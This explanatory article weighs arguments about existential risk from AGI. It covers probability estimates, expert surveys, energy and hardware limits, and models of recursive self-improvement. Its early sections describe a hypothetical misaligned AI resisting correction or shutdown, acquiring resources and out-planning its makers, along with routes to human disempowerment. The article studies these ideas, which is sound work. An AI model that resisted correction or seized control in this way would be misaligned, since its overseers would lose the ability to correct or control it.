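# Would human-like artificial general intelligence pose an existential threat? The technological, economic and evolutionary arguments

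## What the claim says and what it assumes

Existential risk from artificial general intelligence is the possibility that a machine with at least the intellectual range of a person will cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the future. Researchers, company founders and philosophers disagree about how likely this is, and often about what kind of machine they are discussing.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. A superintelligence is far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. The definition of AGI is vague enough that specialists disagree on whether it already exists. When the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that nobody can build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează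 asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims match what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system has aims they did not intend. A system has an aim if it reliably steers towards some outcome, whether or not it has feelings.

An existential threat is something that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's ability to decide its own future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the term mainly for extinction, because that is the focus of most public debate, but notes that philosophers also include permanent collapse and inescapable dystopias. A practical advantage of the wider definition is that it covers a future in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no say in what happens to them.

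### Three meanings of "human-like"

A machine can resemble us in ability, motives or design, and any one of these can occur without the other two. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had superhuman ability at chess but no motives, and it examined about 200 million positions a second, which is nothing like the way a grandmaster thinks. The characters in the computer game The Sims have something like human motives. They get hungry, tired and lonely, and the program steers each of them towards whatever relieves the most pressing need. A few simple rules produce all of this, with no brain-like design and very little ability. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland is an example of similar design alone. In 2015 it simulated about 31,000 neurons of rat cortex with their connections. The model closely followed the biology of a mammal's brain, but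 it had no motives and could do no intellectual work.

The argument for an existential threat depends mostly on what a machine could do. It does not assume that computers lust for power, which critics may well be right to deny, because a machine can have aims that clash with ours without having human motives.

### Four steps and a second route

For a machine to defeat humanity, four things have to be true.

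1. People can build a system with human-level ability across the board, and such a system can come to exceed us.
2. Someone will build it and let it act in the world.
3. Its aims will conflict with ours.
4. It could prevail in that conflict.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the usual case for the last two. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever goal a system ends up with, staying in operation and gaining resources will help it achieve that goal. If it can improve itself, its ability may also grow quickly. So by the time its makers notice that they specified the wrong goal, the system has reason to resist being corrected or switched off, and can out-plan them. Critics dispute every step of this argument. Swoboda and colleagues also describe the separate danger of people using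 AI to make pathogens or chemical weapons, which requires neither AGI nor a system with its own goals.

People could also lose control of the future without any hostile machine, if firms, armies and governments hand work and decisions to AI systems because the systems are better or cheaper. Each handover may be sensible, but by the end nobody needs people as workers, soldiers or officials, and people have little left to bargain with. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, describes the beginning of this process, saying that as AI automates the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it."

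This second route depends on all or most of the first two steps, but not on the third or fourth. Even a complete refutation of the hostile-machine story would therefore not refute it.

### Putting numbers on the steps

If the four steps had probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, their product would be 0.1024, or about one chance in ten. These figures are invented, and other readers will choose different ones. Someone persuaded that intelligence brings no conflicting aims might lower the third to 0.05, which reduces the product to about 0.013. Raising it to 0.9 instead gives 0.23. Since no factor is larger than 1, the product can never exceed the smallest factor, so strong doubt about any one step makes the whole estimate low.

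Sceptics have used this against the claim. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the objection that AI becomes an existential risk only if a long series of conditions holds, and that the failure of any one "would negate the apocalypse". The paper answers that AI already does harm and that the danger grows as the machines become more sophisticated. This answer is weak because present harm establishes none of the four steps. But the objection has other problems.

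The number of steps depends on who divides up the story. If someone splits the same story into ten steps and gives each a probability of 0.8, the probabilities multiply to about 0.11, even though no single step seemed doubtful.

A more serious problem is that the steps depend on one another. The correct formula uses conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have already come true:

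P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

People who estimate each step in isolation tend to forget that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose that AI is equally likely to end up slightly ahead of us or far ahead. If it is slightly ahead, let the chance of conflicting aims be 0.2 and the chance that it prevails 0.1. If it is far ahead, its testers can no longer follow what it is doing, so let those chances be 0.6 and 0.7. Each step still averages 0.4 across the two cases, as before. But the chance that both happen is now the average of 0.02 and 0.42, or 0.22, whereas simple multiplication gave 0.16. This raises the total from 0.10 to 0.14. Dependence can also lower the total. If conflicts of aims show up early, in weak systems, people may refuse to let stronger ones act, and then the second step fails because the third looked so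 likely.

Finally, if one step fails, that rules out only the route that depends on it. If the second route has a probability of 0.1 when no machine takes over, the combined risk is about 0.19. This figure is invented, like the others, but a sceptic who has answered the four steps still has to answer the second route.

### From Samuel Butler to the Statement on AI Risk

The worry is older than the electronic computer. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines", an article that treated machines as a new form of life evolving under human care. He expected them one day to "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". A version of his evolutionary argument is still in use. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably take control at some stage, and in 1965 the statistician I. J.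 Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument most of its present form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence signed by hundreds of experts and public figures. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing did not commit them to any particular probability or mechanism, so two signatories could disagree about all four steps.

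### Who holds which view

Many of the most alarmed people work, or recently worked, at the companies that build these systems. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing to build something they could not control. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, but also said "the risk from present models is low", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", in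 The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about one half. His estimate and Nanda's come from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not a representative sample. Safety staff are over-represented, and people choose that work partly because they are worried.

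Doubters object for different reasons. The computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun both dispute the third step. In 2024 Mitchell called the prospect of AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative", because she does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. LeCun argues that a machine will not try to preserve itself unless someone programs it to. Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on the harms of existing AI, and Nick Clegg, then at Meta, have objected mainly to the attention the subject receives.

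Two surveys of the sceptical literature classify these positions, and neither is neutral. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy group the arguments by the mistake they think each one makes, so their catalogue is more useful for finding the arguments than for judging them. They distinguish sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent, from "denialists", who see no danger worth discussing. The arguments they collect include the claims that superintelligence is centuries away, that nobody understands intelligence well enough to worry about it, and that other problems should come first.

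Swoboda and colleagues look more closely at the last of these, which they call the Distraction Argument. According to this argument, talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy and so draws attention away from present harms. They find no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. The argument concerns the effects of discussing the threat, so the threat could be real even if the argument is entirely correct.

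Surveys of the wider field give a less dramatic picture than the resignations. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the newest large survey to include a question about extinction, and the fourth in a series that AI Impacts, a small research project, has run since 2016. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The details here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About one in ten (2,052) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The general question was how likely AI progress is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three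 versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median was 5% in the 2023 round, so the headline figure doubled in a year. The mean moved much less, from 16.2%. Because people like round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The spread matters more than either average. The 2023 question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, shows that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Disagreement this wide implies that the field has no shared method for estimating the risk.

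The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the question before the discussion began. AI Impacts drew on a much broader group, but nine in ten of those it invited did not reply, and it thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented. Wording matters as well. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the automation of every occupation at 2098, and it cannot fully explain the gap. The extinction question also joins extinction to loss of power and leaves the cause open, so a respondent who fears a hostile superintelligence and one who fears gradual automation may both write 10%.

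### How capable the best systems are

Three measurements from 2026 suggest how near the first step is. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best score in March was 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on a set-up with memory management designed by OpenAI. The foundation does not claim that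 the model is AGI, and the gap between the two scores shows how much performance depends on the software around a model. Open-ended work is harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and models have improved since.

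## Energy and hardware limits on machine intelligence

People who doubt that machines can reach human-level intelligence often point to energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while the largest computers behind current AI systems use as much power as a city. Some argue from this comparison that the laws of physics forbid a machine more intelligent than humans, and others that physics allows one but we can't obtain enough energy and chips to run it.

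The claim that physics rules out human-level machine intelligence is hard to defend, because the human brain already does that level of intellectual work on 20 watts. Physics is also unlikely to set the limit exactly at the level of the brain, which has to fit inside a skull, run on food and be cooled by blood. The claim that energy and hardware supply will be the limit is more serious, and assessing it requires numerical estimates.

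### The Landauer limit

Physics does set a minimum price for ordinary computing. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. Take a memory cell that holds one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and reset it to 0. Before the reset the cell has two possible states, and afterwards it has one. Its entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in, therefore falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. They gain it as heat, and an amount of heat Q released at temperature T adds entropy of Q/T. So Q/T must be at least k ln 2, or

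Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

AI systems spend most of their energy on floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as multiplying two numbers, and on moving the numbers around. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, estimates the maximum FLOPs per joule from the number of bits each operation erases. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At a limit of 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the ceiling is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs per joule, three million times the roughly 10¹³ that current chips manage.

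Nobody knows how to build a chip anywhere near that ceiling. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient the present kind of chip could become. Two uses of energy dominate the estimate.

- **Switching transistors.** A reliable switch needs roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer minimum, and one 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches.
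- **Charging wires.** The energy is the capacitance per metre of wire, times the length of each wire, times the number of wires, times the square of the voltage.

Sampling across the plausible values gives a central estimate of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when they wrote, managed 1.4 × 10¹². That leaves about 207-fold headroom, with a standard deviation of a factor of five either way, so anything from 40-fold to 1,000-fold would be unsurprising. (The paper gives the Landauer limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but its ranges are far too wide for this to matter.)

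According to *AI energy use*, a running data collection from Epoch AI, the research institute where Ho and Erdil worked, AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate a 207-fold gain takes 16 years, so conventional chips would reach their limit in the late 2030s. The limit does not apply to chips that compute with light, analogue chips, or chips that compute inside their own memory.

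The Landauer limit doesn't cover reversible computing, because it applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate destroys information, since an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. The controlled-NOT gate passes its first bit through unchanged and flips the second bit if the first is 1, so applying it twice restores the original pair. A computer built entirely from reversible gates has, in principle, no minimum energy per operation. In practice, it has to store its intermediate results or undo them step by step, and its circuits have to switch slowly to avoid wasting energy as heat. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) points out that it also has to correct errors, which takes energy. Reversible computing therefore weakens the case for treating the Landauer limit as absolute,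 but it can't be counted on for a working AI system soon.

### How much computing a brain does

Testing the claim about supply requires knowing how much computation human-level ability takes, and estimates differ enormously. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) repeats a 2008 estimate that running a copy of a human brain takes between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOPs per second, depending on how much biological detail the copy needs.

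A machine could also do what a brain does without copying it. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on how much computing power would be enough for the brain's tasks. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second would probably be enough. In Open Philanthropy's full report, he gives less than a 10% chance that the tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOPs per second.

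One H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 700 watts. If Carlsmith's preferred estimate for the brain, also about 10¹⁵, is right, a single chip already does as much arithmetic as a brain, while using 35 times the power. If the brain instead performs 10²¹ operations per second, matching it would take a million chips and 700 megawatts. At 10³⁰, it would take about four times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

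The Landauer limit applies to brains too, which helps to narrow the range. At body temperature the limit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. (Sandberg gets 1.6 × 10²² because his value for the limit is too low.) A brain therefore can't perform anything like 10³⁰ irreversible operations per second. A figure that high counts the operations a conventional computer would need to imitate the brain's chemistry, just as simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would take far more operations than the calculator itself performs.

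### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that the supply of energy rules out superintelligence on present computers. They put the argument into what they call the Erasi equation, for Energy Requirement of Artificial SuperIntelligence:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

| Term | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| E(brain) | Power of one human brain | 12 watts | Their estimate from biology |
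| f | How many times more energy a computer needs for the same work | 2.7 × 10¹³ | Simulation of a piece of rodent brain |
| G | Number of human brains to match | 8 billion | World population in 2022 |
| s | Margin by which the machine must win | 3 | A chimpanzee's brain is a third the size of ours |

Multiplying these gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's total output. If the machine has to beat only one person, G is 1 and the result falls to 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, still about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely on current hardware, though they think machines closer to biology might one day achieve it.

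Most of the result comes from f, which is based on the Blue Brain Project, whose supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons. A human brain has 10,000 times as many, which scales the power to 2.7 gigawatts. Dividing by the brain's 12 watts gives 225 million, although the paper prints 900 million. Stiefel and Coggan then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than a real brain. Correcting the division lowers f to about 6.8 × 10¹² and reduces both answers by a factor of four, which makes little difference when the gap is this large.

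A much bigger problem is the assumption that an intelligent machine has to repeat the brain's work. Stiefel and Coggan accept that it need not copy the biology, but insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". Their own figures make this hard to believe. At full speed, their simulated human brain would perform about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs per second. A real brain on 12 watts can erase at most 4 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each of the brain's operations erased a single bit, the simulation would do at least a hundred times as many operations as the brain could. Most of the simulation's work therefore goes on imitating biology, unless the brain is a reversible computer, which seems unlikely for warm tissue that gives off heat with every signal.

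Stiefel and Coggan also concede that leaving out precise biological detail might save a factof 1,000, but say that this would "only reduce, but not solve" the problem. For a single brain it would solve the problem, at least by their own measure, because the requirement falls to 9.7 × 10¹¹ watts, which is less than American generating capacity. Correcting an error in their division lowers it further, to about 240 gigawatts. The Blue Brain machine was also inefficient. It performed about 5 billion FLOPs per joule, while Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of the time, performed 80 billion according to figures in the same paper. Running the job at Frontier's efficiency would take about 16 gigawatts, which is an absurd amount for one mind, but countries build power systems of that size. Epoch AI puts the capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

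The population term is also doubtful. Eight billion people don't think as one team, and most of what their brains do either duplicates what other brains do or keeps a body running. A machine with the combined ability of a few thousand good specialists could be extremely dangerous, and using that number instead of eight billion would reduce G by a factor of a million or more.

Stiefel and Coggan write that highly simplified artificial neurons "will certainly not suffice". Today's large AI models consist of such units, and the best of them are already too capable for METR's tests of long tasks to measure well. This direct evidence makes "certainly" seem far too strong, but it doesn't refute Stiefel and Coggan, because they don't count success in limited domains and no one has shown that simple units can do everything people do.

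### Why a machine need not pay the brain's price

Sandberg made the general case against this kind of argument seven years earlier, in response to the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss had claimed in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's power consumption. The brain uses about 10 watts, so Krauss saw a trillion-fold gap in efficiency. Closing it would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

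Sandberg worked backwards from Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts. At the average energy efficiency of computers at the time, that much power would support 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is more than most estimates of what a brain does. Using the average computer was also odd, since the best graphics chip Sandberg mentions could have performed as many operations with about 16 gigawatts. H100s would need less than 0.3 gigawatts, although this somewhat overstates their advantage because they use lower-precision numbers. Krauss's estimate of the pace of progress, a doubling every three years, was better. Sandberg corrected it to 1.57 years, but Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the period since 2000.

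The more important part of Sandberg's reply is that a machine can do a task differently from a brain. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. Our neurons are fast enough in principle to do it much more quickly, but we have to sort in conscious steps that each take seconds and involve huge numbers of neurons. A machine can represent the list compactly and work on it directly. The brain runs on 20 watts, so human-level thought is possible at that power, but we can't infer from this how much energy another design would need.

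The computation needed to simulate even a single neuron depends on the level of detail. Hodgkin and Huxley's standard model of a neuron's electrical currents takes about 1,200 FLOPs per simulated millisecond. A simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and, he argues, still behaves correctly. Sandberg thinks specialised chips could make simulation another 10 to 100 times more efficient.

Experts can disagree about whether the brain is close to the physical limit because the answer depends on how much computation they assume it does. If every synapse does the work of a full Hodgkin-Huxley model, the brain uses about 17 times the Landauer limit by Sandberg's figures, or about seven times with the correct value. If each nerve impulse only computes the answer to a single yes-or-no question, the brain uses roughly a hundred billion times the limit.

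*Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that brains are near the practical limits of efficiency and infers that a machine which reaches human level will have little room left for rapid improvement. A reader replied that efficiency always means output per unit of something, and gave the example of birds and aeroplanes. A bird may be hard to beat on energy per kilometre, but people wanted speed and cargo and were willing to burn fuel to get them. Similarly, the owners of an AI can pay for more energy than any animal could get from food, so a machine can be much less efficient per joule than a brain and still be more capable.

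Sandberg's argument removes a reason for thinking that machine intelligence must use a lot of energy, but it doesn't show that machine intelligence will use little. He admits that we can't say how much computing is necessary until we understand intelligence.

### Dettmers on the cost of moving data

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dettmers is known for getting large models to run on cheap hardware. He starts from the premise that "computation is physical". To compute anything useful, a machine has to bring information from distant places to one spot and combine it there. Combining the information now takes very little time and energy, but moving it still takes much more.

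The figures that Ho and colleagues collected support him here. A 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching a single bit from main memory uses about 5. Fetching a whole 16-bit number therefore takes roughly 500 times as much energy as multiplying it. Engineers reduce the number of fetches by reusing each number many times, but some tasks allow little reuse. Distance also adds delay, since even light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of the H100's clock.

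Dettmers next argues that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run nearly all large AI models, have stopped improving meaningfully. Since better models need ever more computing power, he concludes that developers have one or perhaps two more years of scaling before further gains become impractical.

The evidence on GPUs is mixed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that performance gains have generally come with higher energy use and higher prices, unlike the gains in ordinary processors in the late twentieth century. Some of the progress also comes from using fewer bits per number, down from 32 to 16, 8 and now 4, which leaves little to cut. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, based on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, predicted that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035 because transistors would stop shrinking. But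 energy efficiency that improves 40% a year doubles in about two years, somewhat less than the 2.7 years that Ho and colleagues cite for the period since 2000.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied within a week. Fu is also a vice-president of Together AI, which sells computing for AI and so has an interest in the answer. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers waste most of what current chips can do, and that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold improvement. The best training runs often reach only about 20% of a chip's theoretical performance, according to Plushcap's *Research POV*, a summary of his post. Using the chips fully would therefore bring a fivefold gain, and the rest of the tenfold improvement would have to come from better designs. Some of the waste is the problem that Dettmers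 describes, because a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data.

Dettmers and Fu debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu added that today's models don't yet reflect the hardware companies have recently installed, because developers trained them on older and smaller clusters. A reader commenting on the essay objected that Dettmers ignores analogue components such as memristors, which can store a number and compute with it in the same place. They would directly address the problem of moving data, but nobody has yet trained a leading model on them.

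Dettmers's forecast runs to December 2027 at the latest, so ten months of evidence cannot settle it, but so far the evidence is against it. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles also rose sharply between March and September. Any limits on the chips have therefore not yet stopped the models from improving, though some of that gain surely came from better algorithms and training, so the scores don't rule out such limits.

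Dettmers must be right that growth in data centre power will eventually slow. The largest AI data centre now has a capacity of about 946 megawatts. If the record kept doubling every ten months, a single site would need the entire present generating capacity of the United States in under nine years, which won't happen. But for his title to be true, growth must slow before AGI arrives, and the resources needed to move data cannot establish that on their own. He also seems to rest part of his case on a comparison with the brain. In an older forum comment, tim_dettmers wrote that silicon could never match the density of computing that the brain achieves on 20 watts, because it would overheat. This may well be true, but a data centre can spread its chips over a large site and cool them with water.

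Dettmers does not think current AI is weak. In January 2026 he disclosed that a model had written more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, and he advised having AI agents write over 90% of all code and text.

### What 946 megawatts could run

Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, with a capacity of 946 megawatts, as the largest operating AI data centre in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). At 20 watts per brain, that capacity equals the power used by about 47 million human brains.

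This comparison shows that energy is not scarce. A machine could be 47 million times less efficient than a brain and still run at human level on Colossus 2's power supply. The comparison does not show that Colossus 2 does the thinking of 47 million people, or even of one, because watts measure only the power it uses.

Epoch AI estimates that GPUs take about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, with the rest going to other equipment and cooling. That would give the site's GPUs about 380 megawatts, enough for 540,000 chips like the H100, with a combined peak of 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs per second. The site could match the computation of 540,000 brains if each brain requires 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, but only about half of one brain if it requires 10²¹. At 20% utilisation, both figures shrink by a factor of five. Because the two estimates for the brain differ by a factor of a million, uncertainty about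 the brain affects the result far more than uncertainty about the data centre.

Carlsmith also warns that having enough computing power is not the same as knowing how to build the system. Forethought estimates that all the learning in a human lifetime takes about 10²⁴ FLOPs, which Colossus 2 could perform in half an hour at peak speed. Developers have been training models with more computation than this for years, but none of those models learned as efficiently as a child does. At least on this estimate, developers need a better method, which neither more electricity nor a lower Landauer limit would provide.

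### Whether a high ceiling protects anyone

A physical limit on hardware protects us only if machines would reach it before becoming dangerous. The Landauer limit allows about three million times the energy efficiency of current chips, and the practical limit for conventional chips is around 200 times that of the H100. Both limits are too high to make machine intelligence any safer.

Forethought estimates that, in addition to improvements in the chips themselves, the energy available to AI chips could grow about 300,000-fold on Earth. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity at the time of the estimate. That share could rise a hundredfold, and ground-based solar power could capture about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. These physical limits ignore cost, politics and diminishing returns, so they are poor forecasts, but they show how much room for growth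 remains.

A hardware shortage is more likely than the laws of physics to protect us from human-level machines, but it would have to be severe. The 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 could power roughly 17 million H100s. Even if matching one brain takes 10²¹ FLOPs per second, a figure Carlsmith thinks is probably too high, those chips could match about 17 brains at peak performance. A shortage would rule out human-level machines altogether only if the requirement were even higher and developers found no shortcuts.

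The price of electricity is not much of a barrier at present. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 chip for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, while the chip itself sold for $30,000. Electricity will matter more if chips become cheaper, because computing cannot cost less than the electricity it uses.

Energy and hardware limits can slow the spread of machine intelligence. If the first human-level system needs a whole data centre, there will be few copies at the start, and each will depend on a site that is easy to see from the air. If chip efficiency levels off in the late 2030s, later systems will spread more slowly. Both limits would give people more time to find out what such a system is trying to do, and to keep it away from anything important until they know.

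## Whether a human-level system could improve itself far beyond human level

Physical limits leave plenty of room for intelligence above human level. In 1965 I. J. Good explained how machines might get there quickly in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", now called a superintelligence. Since designing machines is intellectual work, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He wanted this to happen, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

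The process could start with a less capable machine than Good's. People already improve AI, so a system that can do everything human AI researchers do could improve it too. The improved system could then do that research better, and so on, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. According to a research note from METR (2026), some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. News that recursive self-improvement "has begun" may therefore mean only that AI is contributing to AI research.

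An intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow even if every machine could design a better successor. If the first improvement adds one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter and so on, the improvements can continue forever without adding more than two units in total. An explosion requires gains to keep coming at least as fast as before.

### A model of the loop

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model what happens once AI systems do all AI research. They hold the number of chips fixed, so only the software improves. In a simplified version of their model, each doubling of the total research effort so far yields r doublings of software quality.

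To double the software again, researchers need 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous doubling took. But the researchers are now AI systems running on software that is twice as good, so they get through the work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, ten doublings take a little over six months and make the software about a thousand times better. The infinite series 1 + 0.89 + 0.79 + ... adds up to about 9.2, so in the model software quality reaches infinity in just over nine months.

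If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. The tenth takes more than 14 months, and the first ten together take about four and a half years. Progress continues but keeps slowing, so an r below 1 rules out an explosion. Software could still become a thousand times better within a few years.

The model must fail before software efficiency reaches infinity. After fifty doublings at r = 1.2, the next takes only about two hours, which is too short to train and test a large model. Software also can't become infinitely efficient, because every task takes some computation and the chips can do only so much per second. Davidson and Houlden therefore add a ceiling on efficiency and lower r by a fixed amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling.

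One estimate puts r, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It puts the ceiling on software improvement between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first system that can automate AI research. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, r falls below 1 after five or six doublings, when the software is about 45 times better. Progress then stops accelerating but continues more slowly.

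Their full model also accounts for researchers getting in each other's way when they work side by side. They give a probability of about 60% that AI would make three years of recent progress in one year, and about 20% that it would make ten years' worth. They admit that much of this is guesswork, especially the ceiling. Their forecast is still far more cautious than claims that a machine could become all-powerful over a weekend.

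### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks such growth is improbable. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the problems themselves become harder.

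Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but the model already includes this effect. Growth depends on whether they get harder to find faster than the researchers improve, and one of his own examples suggests that they need not. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the end this took 18 times as much research effort. Thorstad corrects Nick Bostrom, who had treated the effort as roughly constant when he used this history to argue for explosive growth. However, the transistor count doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while the effort doubled only about four times. That is about five doublings of the transistor count for each doubling of effort, so r is about 5. People did most of the chip research, and their numbers did not grow along with the transistor count, so progress did not explode.

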